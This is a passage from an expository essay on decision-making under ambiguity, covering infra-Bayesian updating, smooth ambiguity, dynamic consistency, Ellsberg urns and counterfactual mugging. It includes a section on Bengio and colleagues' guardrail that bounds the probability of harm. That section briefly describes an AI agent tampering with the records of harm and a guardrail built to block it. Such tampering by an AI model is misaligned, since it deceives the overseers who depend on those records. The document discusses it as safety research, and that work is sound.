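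They prove that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a simple unprecedented event before a mentor does. Their safety bound, unlike the earlier one, doesn't get worse as the environment becomes more complex. They also give a rate for the agent's regret, which is how much less it earns than its best mentor would have. By step T, the agent falls noticeably short on at most roughly T^(2/3) steps. The true environment must again have positive prior probability. Soares had recommended much the same thing in 2014: writing how bad ruin would be into the utilities instead of adopting a special rule. The agent's caution therefore depends on how large a loss its designers write in, and a possibility that becomes improbable enough stops mattering, which would not happen under a minimum over a fixed set.

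### A bound on the probability of harm

Someone who only wants to veto dangerous actions doesn't need a worst case for an agent's whole reward. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how high the true probability of harm from a proposed action could be, given a posterior over theories of the world. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. The average of the members' harm estimates can be wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one, but in practice some of the theories are very implausible, so there has to be a way to exclude them.

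When data arrive as independent draws from one fixed distribution, one method estimates the probability of harm using the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. A theorem shows that after enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, but it does not give the amount of data needed.

For other data they rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest estimate of harm among the theories that count. Here is an invented example with four theories:

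| Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

With α = 0.01, all four theories count and the bound on the probability of harm is 0.9. Raising α to 0.05 lowers the bound to 0.2, and raising it to 0.1 lowers it to 0.01. The ordinary posterior average is about 0.038, so a worst case over too few theories can be less cautious than the average. A guardrail that rejects any action with more than a 2% chance of harm would reject this action if it used the average but allow it if it used the bound with α = 0.1.

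The guarantee holds only if α is small enough. Under Bayesian conditioning, misleading evidence can lower the posterior probability of the true theory, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior probability. So if α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always counts and the bound holds at every step. In practice, the designer doesn't know which theory is true, so they have to guess a lower limit for its prior. The proof does not cover theories with a prior of zero.

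Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a small gambling problem with ten arms, where a reward above a threshold blows up the machine and ends the episode. The agent starts with a uniform prior over 1,024 possible reward rules. The guarantee with δ = 0.05 would require α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, so the extra computation brought fairly little benefit. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the problems left to solve.

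Taking the worst case may be more useful when the data can't distinguish between theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when someone will record that harm has occurred. The two fit equally well while the records are accurate, so the evidence never favours the correct one. With α small enough, the set of theories is very likely to contain both for as long as the records stay accurate. If the correct theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, a guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

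Many examples of this kind of caution need only a posterior, not a worst case. In *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023), a talk by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a robot faces two doors and has two equally probable theories. On one theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. On the other, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing if it goes right. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it has a 1/2 chance of picking the second and going left, and that theory has a 1/2 chance of being wrong, so people die with probability 1/4. A robot that keeps both theories in mind goes right, but so would a plain expected-value maximizer if it minds deaths much more than it likes cake.

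Bengio's later work relies on the posterior alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that keeps a Bayesian posterior over theories, favouring those that are simple and fit the data, because a system that settles on one theory can be confidently wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop that design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A predictor approximates the posterior, and a guardrail withholds any output that would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a fixed threshold, compared with giving no output. The guardrail's caution comes entirely from this threshold, rather than from a search for the most pessimistic plausible theory.

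Under assumptions about training, the 2026 paper bounds the probability of ending up with a predictor that underestimates harm, relative to the posterior, in the coordinated way a serious disaster would require. It explicitly leaves open whether the posterior itself reflects the dangers. The 2024 bound does address the gap between the posterior average and the truth, but it requires a known lower bound on the true theory's prior probability.

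### Smooth ambiguity

A minimum over models is abrupt, since a model counts fully or not at all. In 2005, the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a gradual alternative, the smooth ambiguity model. The agent has a probability μ(P) for each model P, and values a plan at

sum over P of μ(P) × φ(E_P[plan]),

where φ is an increasing function. (With infinitely many models the sum becomes an integral.) As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains the formula, the agent works out the plan's expected utility under each model, transforms each result by φ, and averages the transformed results. If φ is a straight line, the order of averaging makes no difference and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, so that it rises more and more slowly, a gain under a model where the plan already does well counts for less than an equal gain under a model where it does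 badly.

In the coin game, let the two environments have equal weight and let φ be the square root:

| Plan | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.787 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Say "tails" on tails, and "heads" a quarter of the time on heads | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.791 |

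A Bayesian with the least favourable prior is indifferent between these plans, but the smooth agent ranks them and puts the maximin plan first. Any strictly concave φ would do the same here. For plans that say "tails" on tails, the two expected values always add up to 1.25, so the average of φ over the two values is highest when they are equal, as they are under the maximin plan.

The match with maximin depends on the weights. If COPY has a weight of 0.9, the square-root agent matches the coin, a policy that earns only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent would need a much more sharply curved φ to prefer always saying "tails" over matching the coin. With φ(x) = −e^(−ax), for example, a has to be above about 8.8. As a grows without limit, the agent's choices approach those of a maximin agent that considers every model with positive weight. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024)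 describes smooth preferences as a less extreme version of maximin ones.

Separating μ from φ solves a problem that Hill raised for credal sets, which seem to mix an agent's beliefs with its dislike of uncertainty. *Playing it Safe* (2023) points out that a more curved φ makes a smooth agent more averse to uncertainty. This leaves its probabilities unchanged. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) stresses that μ can be a posterior as well as a prior, so an agent can condition by Bayes's rule and then apply the same φ.

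The smooth agent still departs from its earlier plan to say "heads" a quarter of the time. After heads, with the weights still even and φ strictly concave, it prefers to say "heads" half of the time. The element-by-element agent with private randomness makes the same switch. Both switch because conditioning drops what they would have earned on tails.

The smooth model also lacks a guarantee of the kind that Cohen and Hutter or Bengio and colleagues prove. Its formula describes how an agent weighs its options and doesn't predict how well they will turn out. The formula also requires a probability for each model, so someone with no grounds for assigning a probability to COPY cannot fill in μ. The smooth model is therefore better suited to an agent that has such probabilities but doesn't want to rely on them completely.

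### Probabilities over credal sets

Appel and Kosoy put the worst case on the inside. Their agent has several hypotheses, each of which is a credal set or a more general infradistribution, and gives them ordinary weights ζ₁ to ζₙ that add up to 1. If hᵢ(f) is the lower expectation of a payoff f under hypothesis i, the agent values f at

h(f) = ζ₁h₁(f) + … + ζₙhₙ(f).

An agent that keeps probabilities in one layer and worst cases in another can take an alarming possibility into account without letting it alone determine the choice. Suppose an agent is playing a gambling game and a meteor might strike. If it plays on, it expects 0.6 without a meteor and 0 with one. If it stops to call its parents, it expects 0.5 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. An agent with a single credal set containing both cases compares the worst cases, 0 and 0.1, and makes the call, however unlikely the meteor is. An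 agent that gives 95% to "the game goes on as normal" and 5% to "anything could happen" values playing at 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and calling at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.48, so it plays.

Putting a credal set over the credal sets would not help. The worst of the sets' worst cases is the worst case over all their members together, so the agent would return to its earlier behavior.

When such an agent learns something, it can update each hypothesis separately and then change the weights. Appel and Kosoy prove this in their Theorem 6, which they call "InfraBayes". For each hypothesis, let

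Sᵢ = hᵢ(L + (1 − L)g) − hᵢ((1 − L)g),

which is the denominator in their update formula, with L marking the observed event and g the off-branch payoff. The new weight of hypothesis i is

ζᵢSᵢ / (ζ₁S₁ + … + ζₙSₙ),

and the updated value of any payoff is the average of its updated values under the separate hypotheses, using the new weights.

The proof is to substitute the weighted sum h into the update formula. The numerator becomes a sum with one term for each hypothesis, equal to ζᵢSᵢ times the updated value under that hypothesis. The denominator becomes the sum of the ζᵢSᵢ. Dividing gives the result, provided the denominator isn't zero.

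This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with Sᵢ as the probability that hypothesis i gave to the observation. If every hypothesis is a single distribution, Sᵢ is P(E) under that distribution, and the rule is exactly Bayes's. For a credal set, Sᵢ also depends on the off-branch payoff. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights. The first gives an event a probability of 0.9, the second gives only a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and the event happens.

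| Off-branch payoff g | S for the first hypothesis | S for the second | New weight of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

When g = 0, the agent earns nothing under the second hypothesis unless the event happens, so the worst case is the event's lowest probability, 0.2, and only that much is at stake. When g = 1, the agent already has the best payoff if the event doesn't happen, so it can lose only if the event happens, which has probability 0.6 in the worst case. For any off-branch payoff, S for a credal set lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives to the event. The new weight of the first hypothesis therefore stays between 0.60 and 0.82, the same range an ordinary Bayesian would get by trying each member of the second hypothesis in turn.

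The difference can affect decisions. If the agent can choose between a sure 0.7 and a ticket that pays 1 if the first hypothesis is correct and 0 otherwise, it takes the ticket if g was 0 and the sure payment if g was 1. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the new weight is hard to read purely as a degree of belief. More evidence makes the problem smaller. If the event happens in ten rounds out of ten, and the second hypothesis allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.6 in each round, the first hypothesis ends up with a weight of at least 0.98 for either value of g. The agent can therefore learn which hypothesis to favour even when the credal set inside a hypothesis is too wide for it to learn anything within that hypothesis.

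The weights also deal with the case where the infra-Bayesian update breaks down, as it did after heads in the coin game with a third environment, whose coin always lands tails. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 each to the original pair of environments and the set of three. After heads, S is 0.5 for the pair and 0 for the set of three, so the pair gets all the weight and the agent says "tails", as it should. But the set of three lost its weight because nothing the agent did could improve its worst case. The observation didn't refute that set, which still contains COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

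### What the outer weights mean

In the comments on a 2025 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, a reader who had been discussing the theory with Aram Ebtekar called this arrangement strange. The agent treats the choice among hypotheses as if it were random with known odds, then assumes the worst within each one. The reader asked where the agent would get a probability distribution over credal sets if it uses them because the truth is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe.

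Kosoy gave four replies. First, averages over a prior and worst cases are both standard ways to measure regret in reinforcement learning, and the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. Second, the average is optional, and her own papers prove bounds that hold for every hypothesis in a class, with no prior over them. Third, an agent can also have Knightian uncertainty about the hypotheses, by using a set of priors over them, and the average and the worst case are then the two extremes of a more general measure. Fourth, if an agent does have a prior over hypotheses, its average regret is the gap between its performance and that of an agent that already knew which hypothesis was true, so it is a natural measure of how well the agent learns.

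The fourth reply explains why the weights are useful, but not where they come from. When pressed on this, Kosoy answered that the true world is probably not among the hypotheses, but a coarser description of it may be, such as "every other bit is 0". One could start from a prior that favours simple but intractable descriptions of the world, then replace each description with a less detailed credal set that is easier to work with. Each credal set would keep the weight of the description it replaced.

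Kosoy also suggested reading the weights as priorities. An agent can't learn every hypothesis equally fast, and it makes sense to tolerate more regret on the complicated ones. Because regret is never negative, a low weighted average bounds it more tightly under hypotheses with more weight. If the average is at most 0.01, the regret under a hypothesis with weight 0.1 is at most 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. Under one with weight 0.001, the bound is 10, which is no constraint if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

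The second reading, which treats the weights as priorities, seems safer. Credal hypotheses can overlap. For example, "every other bit is 0" and "every fourth bit is 0" may both be true of the same world, so their weights can't be the probabilities of rival possibilities, as a Bayesian's weights are. Priorities don't need to be interpreted that way, although the agent's designer still has to choose them.

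## Whether an update must keep to the earlier plan

In the coin game, an agent that updates each distribution in its credal set separately can abandon the plan it made before the toss. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan, but only by continuing to count what it would have earned on tails. However it updates, an agent that chooses by the worst case over a general credal set cannot always keep to its plan and also ignore the outcomes that its observation has ruled out.

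Another of Ellsberg's examples shows why. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent's credal set contains every distribution that gives black a probability of 1/3. The agent bets on black or on red, and the bet also specifies the payoff if the ball is yellow.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
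| On black, yellow pays 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| On red, yellow pays 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On black, yellow pays 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| On red, yellow pays 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

A maximin agent bets on black if yellow pays nothing. If yellow pays 1, it bets on red, because exactly 80 of the balls are red or yellow. Many people choose the same way.

Now suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it has to name a colour. It has no reason to plan differently, since its choice only matters if the ball is not yellow. But once it hears "not yellow", the two decisions look identical, because in both the right colour pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0. An agent that then ignores the yellow case must choose the same colour in both decisions, which means abandoning one of its plans. If it updates element by element, its probability of black ranges from 1/3 to 1 and its probability of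 red from 0 to 2/3, so it bets on black both times.

Economists call the practice of ignoring ruled-out outcomes "consequentialism", which has little to do with the ethical theory of that name. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi describes a choice of two from three options: consequentialism, dynamic consistency, and freedom to represent any attitude to Knightian uncertainty.

### Updates that keep the plan

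Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, looked for updates that keep the agent to its plan and still leave it with an ordinary credal set. They require that, after the agent learns that event E has happened, the chosen plan is at least as good as every available plan that agrees with it outside E. They exclude plans that differ outside E because an agent that knows E has happened would always rather have staked its whole budget on E.

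Hanany and Klibanoff's updates apply Bayes's rule to some of the distributions in the set and drop the rest. The agent first conditions a distribution under which its plan is best after E. It may then add others under which the plan's expected value after E is at least as high as under the first. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that such an update always exists if every distribution in the set gives E positive probability. In the urn example, if yellow pays nothing, the agent can keep the distributions on which black is at least as likely as red. Its probability of black then runs from 1/2 to 1. If yellow pays 1, it can keep those on which red is at least as likely as black, and its probability of red then runs from 1/2 to 2/3.

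Both sets include the distribution that makes the two colours equally likely, but a variant of one of their examples shows that one update cannot always serve both decisions. Suppose the agent has a third option, which pays 0.6 on both black and red and leaves the yellow payoff unchanged. Before any news, this option guarantees 0.2 if yellow pays nothing and 0.6 if yellow pays 1, so the original plans are still the best. After "not yellow", the third option is worth 0.6. The agent then needs a lower probability of black of at least 0.6 to stay with black, and a lower probability of red of at least 0.6 to stay with red, but no credal set can satisfy both conditions.

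Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any update of this kind must depend on which options were available. It need not depend on which of several equally good plans the agent chose, but removing that dependence can eliminate the agent's uncertainty about a probability. In one of their examples, the agent can keep a range of 0.125 to 0.6 for the probability of some state if it chose one plan, and 0.6 to about 0.78 if it chose another. An update that ignores the choice leaves only 0.6.

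They also show that no update that produces a credal set can preserve the agent's whole ranking of what to do after E, as opposed to just its best choice. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the whole ranking without needing a list of the available options. This doesn't contradict their theorem, because the update usually produces something more general than a credal set. The infra-Bayesian agent has to remember its off-branch payoff, while Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has to remember what it could have chosen. Neither requirement seems prohibitive in small problems, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that it describes as easy to implement.

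### Whether inconsistency condemns worst-case choice

Some critics see this conflict as a reason to give up the maximin rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), defines a choice as rational if the person who made it would not regret it after hearing a full analysis of it that adds no new facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply this test to a maximin agent who faces the three-colour urn with a prize of $10.

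Suppose first that the agent does not foresee its own change of mind. It can take a free bet on "black or yellow", or pay a cent for the right to choose between black and red later, with yellow winning either way. It pays the cent because it plans to choose red. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, it updates element by element and chooses black. It ends up with the bet it could have had free, so it is a cent worse off whatever the colour of the ball.

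If the agent does foresee the change, it avoids the news, as it did with the matching coins. With yellow paying $10, betting on red guarantees an expected $6.67. But the agent knows that if it hears "not yellow" it will bet on black, which, judged in advance, guarantees only $3.33. It would therefore pay up to $3.33 not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused to look at free data would be rightly embarrassed. They accept that it can be sensible to restrict one's own future choices to guard against an opponent or an addiction, but here the agent is protecting itself from its own way of modelling uncertainty, which it could change.

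An agent that keeps its plan avoids both problems but is sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays nothing, but the agent can spend $3 beforehand to raise the yellow payoff to $10. It pays, because betting on red then guarantees $6.67 − $3 = $3.67, whereas without the payment it could guarantee only $3.33, by betting on black. It would decline at a price of $4. After "not yellow", the agent therefore bets on red if it paid and on black if it didn't, even though it has the same evidence in both cases and the choice of colour can make the same difference to its winnings. The infra-Bayesian agent behaves this way, so its dynamic consistency does not answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism.

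Siniscalchi agrees that an agent that ends up a cent poorer for nothing is irrational, but he defends the one that avoids the news. Such an agent follows a principle that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s. It treats its later choices as facts about the world and picks the best plan among those it will actually carry out. In Siniscalchi's view, the agent weighs the value of the news against the loss of control over what it does next, so avoiding the news does not make it averse to information.

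He separates the two with another version of the game. An agent that chooses without the news can bet either on "black or yellow" or on red alone, and the most it can guarantee itself is $3.33. If it hears the news first and can bind itself, it would plan to take red after "not yellow" and "black or yellow" after "yellow". That plan guarantees $6.67, so the news would be worth $3.33. An agent that can't bind itself will take "black or yellow" whatever it hears, which guarantees only $3.33, so the loss of control exactly cancels the value of the news. An agent that could commit to any plan would never lose by getting information, because it could commit to ignoring the information.

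This rebuts the charge that the agent is incoherent, but foresight does not remove the loss. In the version of the coin game where REVERSE HEADS pays 0.1 for saying "heads" on heads, an agent that plans around its later choices can secure only 0.3, and would pay up to 0.2 to bind itself to the plan worth 0.5. Siniscalchi says that if an agent has kept its preferences after reflection, critics who object to the inconsistency are only reporting their own taste for consistency. That may be a fair defense of someone who already has such preferences, but someone still deciding which update rule to adopt can reasonably count the 0.2 against this one.

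*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein by pointing out that many of their arguments do not apply to more recent models of choice under Knightian uncertainty, and that Ellsberg's examples are not the best place to look for reasons to be averse to such uncertainty.

Siniscalchi doubted that abstract argument would settle which property to give up and hoped for evidence about what people do. In 2012 Adam Dominiak, Peter Dürsch and Jean-Philippe Lefort published an experiment on a dynamic version of the three-colour urn, in which subjects acted in line with consequentialism more often than with dynamic consistency. When the two conflict, people seem to behave more like the agent that updates element by element than like the infra-Bayesian. This has little bearing on how people ought to choose. People also commonly let sunk costs sway them, and Al-Najjar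 and Weinstein remark that being widespread does not make an error correct.

### Escaping the conflict

Peter Grünwald, Dawid's co-author on worst-case priors, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern explain the change of mind by treating the maximin agent as playing a game against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the credal set. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the agent does best to follow the plan it would make in advance. If he can pick after seeing the observation, the agent does best to condition every distribution and take the minimum again. An agent that makes a plan and then recalculates has switched from the first game to the second.

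On this diagnosis, neither way of choosing is irrational in itself, and the agent should use the one that fits the game it is in. In the coin game, the environment is fixed from the start as either COPY or REVERSE HEADS. If the agent takes a new minimum after heads, it gives the imaginary bookie a second move that the set-up does not allow. That seems a good reason to keep to the plan.

For some credal sets, a second move would not help the bookie. Suppose the agent will learn whether E happened. Take any three distributions P, Q and R from its set, and build a new one that gives each event A the probability

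R(E) × P(A given E) + R(not E) × Q(A given not E).

The set is rectangular if it always contains the new distribution. The bookie can then choose the worst probability for E, the worst distribution after E and the worst distribution after not-E independently of one another. A plan's lower expectation is therefore the minimum, over R in the set, of

R(E) × (lower expectation given E) + R(not E) × (lower expectation given not E).

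This has almost the same form as the formula that makes a Bayesian consistent. Improving what the agent would do after E can never lower the total. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove in *Recursive multiple-priors* that agents that use the maximin rule at every stage are dynamically consistent if and only if their sets are rectangular and they update element by element. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) give a similar condition for smooth preferences in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.

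Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent is going to learn. The set for the three-colour urn is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is black, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. One distribution in the set has no red balls, so it gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3. Another has no yellow balls, so given "not yellow" it gives black a probability of 1/3. Combining the first distribution's probability of "not yellow" with the second's conditional probability of black gives black a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but every distribution in the set gives black 1/3.

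The agent could add the missing distributions to its set. Its probability of black would run from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that 40 of the 120 balls are black. A bet on "red or yellow" would guarantee nothing, while "black or yellow" would still guarantee 1/3. The agent would be consistent, but it would no longer make the second of Ellsberg's choices.

The same thing happens in the coin game. The enlarged set includes a distribution under which the agent is in COPY if the coin shows heads and in REVERSE HEADS if it shows tails. Always saying "tails" and matching the coin now both guarantee 0.25, so the agent is indifferent between them before the toss as well as after heads. It has become consistent by guarding against an environment that changes with the coin, which it knows cannot happen. Rectangular sets make more sense when conditions may change from one step to the next, for example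 if a coin's chance of heads could take any value from 0.4 to 0.6 on each toss, regardless of its value on earlier tosses. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover any information the agent might receive, not only the kinds it handles well.

A different escape keeps the set as it is and drops the maximin rule. The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that an agent prefers one plan to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. If the distributions disagree, the agent has no preference. For two plans that agree outside E,

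E_P[first] − E_P[second] = P(E) × (E_P[first given E] − E_P[second given E]).

When P(E) is above zero, the two differences have the same sign, so the distributions are unanimous after E exactly when they were unanimous before. Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, prove that among rules that condition some or all of the distributions, only element-by-element updating guarantees dynamic consistency for these agents. But only maximum-likelihood updating protects them from dilation in general, and no rule guarantees both for every credal set. If the set is rectangular, the two rules agree.

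Bewley's agent is consistent partly because it has few preferences. In the coin game, always saying "tails" is better in REVERSE HEADS and matching the coin is better in COPY, so the agent cannot rank these two policies before the toss. After the coin lands heads, it cannot rank saying "heads" and saying "tails" either. Bewley added a principle of inertia, by which the agent stays with the status quo unless some alternative is better under every distribution.

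An agent could combine this with worst-case planning by choosing its plan with the maximin rule before the toss, then treating that plan as the status quo and conditioning every distribution by Bayes's rule. If some change looked better under every distribution after heads, then by the formula above it would already have raised the plan's expected value under every distribution before the toss, and the plan would not have had the highest guarantee. The agent therefore never leaves its plan. It says "tails" after heads, even in the version of the game where an agent that recalculates the minimum after the toss would switch.

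This gives a Bayesian updater much of what the infra-Bayesian update provides, but inertia helps little once something has gone wrong. If the agent has mistakenly committed itself to saying "heads" on tails, it can use the infra-Bayesian update to work out the best response on heads, whereas under inertia it would simply continue as before. Inertia also gives no guidance in situations that the plan did not cover. Beissner and Zierhut acknowledge that inertia is controversial and that critics may fault it for lacking an axiomatic foundation.

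### Whether the updated state is still a belief

As in the bell example, the infra-Bayesian agent's bets in the three-colour urn after it hears "not yellow" depend on what it would have earned if the ball had been yellow. If yellow would have paid nothing, its worst case is an urn with no red balls, and it acts as if it were certain that the ball is black. If yellow would have paid 1, its worst case is an urn with no yellow balls, and it acts as if red were twice as likely as black.

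Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and that something that also changes with the payoffs in ruled-out outcomes should not be called a belief. Siniscalchi, who otherwise disagrees with them, shares some of this worry. He considers an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red and the rest are yellow, and applies one of Hanany and Klibanoff's updates after the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow would have paid 1, the agent keeps only the distribution that makes all three colours equally likely, so it has no Knightian uncertainty left. If yellow would have paid nothing, it keeps the whole set of distributions. Ellsberg had described this kind of uncertainty as depending on the amount and quality of a person's information, but the agent has the same information in both cases.

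Part of the objection can be answered, because only the off-branch value in the infra-Bayesian's a-measures depends on the plan. The agent could report the conditioned distributions as its opinion, which is exactly the set that element-by-element updating gives, and use the scale factors and off-branch values only for choosing. But different sets of a-measures can count as the same infradistribution, and it isn't always possible to separate opinion from plan from the infradistribution alone.

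A defender can also say that the agent has good reason to care about the branch it is not in. Before the toss it wanted a high guarantee over heads and tails together, and learning that the coin landed heads need not change that. Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on the forum LessWrong in 2009, is an extreme test of this argument. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

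Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, an agent that conditions on what it sees refuses, because paying would lose $100 and refusing would lose nothing. The agent can therefore break its plan even if it has a single prior. The usual proof that Bayesians are consistent assumes that changing what an agent does after one observation doesn't change its payoffs after others. That assumption fails here because the predictor's payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

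Appel and Kosoy represent such a problem with two environments, one for each prediction. They add the fiction that an agent receives an enormous reward, which they call Nirvana, if it acts against the prediction. The worst case for any plan is then the environment in which the prediction is correct. After tails, with N for the size of the reward, the amounts in dollars are:

| Prediction | Scale factor | Off-branch value | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
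|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 5,000 + 0.5N |
| The agent refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5N | 0 |

If N is at least 9,900, paying guarantees $4,950 and refusing guarantees $0, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. An agent that updated each of the same two environments separately would refuse, because its worst case would be −$100 if it paid and $0 if it refused.

According to Appel, the device works well when an agent that the predictor has misjudged has a reasonable chance (here, one half) of proving it wrong. It can fail in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. If the driver wrongly leaves the traveller in the desert, the traveller never gets the chance to prove him wrong by paying.

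Counterfactual mugging shows that someone who knew the game was coming would want to be the kind of agent that pays. The example will not persuade someone who thinks ruled-out outcomes are irrelevant, because the agent gives up $100 for the sake of a payment it knows it will not receive. Kosoy thinks standards for belief should come from standards for acting well. On that view, an updated state that is partly a record of the plan does not have a serious fault.

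The alignment researcher Abram Demski has questioned whether a rational agent must follow a fixed update rule at all, which both sides assume. He is sympathetic to "radical probabilism", a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which holds that an agent can rationally change its beliefs without learning any particular proposition. For instance, someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion but no new evidence to cite. Demski doubts that rationality always requires Bayes's rule, and he has the same doubt about the infra-Bayesian update. He suspects that an infra-Bayesian would need some unrealistic assumptions to justify preferring its own update to all others, though he is not sure which ones.

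Kosoy replied that a change of this sort is equivalent to updating on hidden evidence. An agent can have Knightian uncertainty about the results of computations as well as about the world, and treat each result as an observation when it arrives. A change of mind that seems to lack evidence is then an ordinary update on something the agent has worked out. Demski accepted the equivalence but wanted an account of rational change that does not have to specify the hidden evidence.

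His doubt matters for dynamic consistency because the infra-Bayesian proof compares plans before and after an observation using the same set of beliefs. If the agent has also been thinking in the meantime and has realized that it misjudged some plans, the proof gives it no reason to keep its original plan.

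## What each approach guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true

An agent in the coin game knows that it is in either COPY or REVERSE HEADS, so one of its hypotheses is true however it updates. Outside such games, an agent rarely has a hypothesis that is exactly true. Kosoy's main argument for credal sets concerns a learner whose hypotheses are all false. It would matter even to someone who thinks that Ellsberg's subjects are confused and that agents may revise their plans.

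### Why an agent cannot model its whole world

In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent that is part of the world cannot have an exact model of that world among its hypotheses. First, an exact model would predict the agent's own actions, but an agent that looks up the prediction and does the opposite makes the model false. Second, a learner has to compute and compare the predictions of many hypotheses, so each hypothesis must take less computation than the learner, while a world that contains the learner takes at least as much computation as the learner does.

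The same problem arises between agents. If one agent is powerful enough to model another exactly, the second usually cannot model the first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has studied reflective oracles, idealized devices that let agents model each other. Kosoy considers them fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and what kind of prior to use.

Gelb (2025) makes the same case in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. A reader objected that a learner may be able to identify a true hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown rule assigns each network of points and links either the size of its largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of its largest group with no links. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But the learner can ask about a network of n points that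 are all linked to each other. If the answer is n, the first rule is correct, and if it is 1, the second is. A commenter replied that the example works but such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. Even after identifying the right rule in the network example, the learner still can't use it to predict the next answer, which it would need to do to make decisions.

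False hypotheses are often good enough. Gelb describes an agent that believes a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, with every chance equally likely at the start. After h heads in N tosses, it assigns heads a probability of (h + 1) / (N + 2) on the next toss. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this probability approaches 1/2, so the agent gets the frequency right even though it misses the pattern. Now suppose the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 tosses the agent has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3, just before a run of 32 tails. By the end of that run it gives tails a probability of about 2/3, just before 64 heads. However much data the agent sees, its probability of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and it favors the wrong side at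 the start of each new run.

A credal set can leave parts of the world unspecified, so a hypothesis much smaller than the world can still be exactly true. Using credal sets doesn't guarantee this, though. "Each toss has a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3" is also false of this coin, since every toss is certain to land the way it does.

### A mixture over the set

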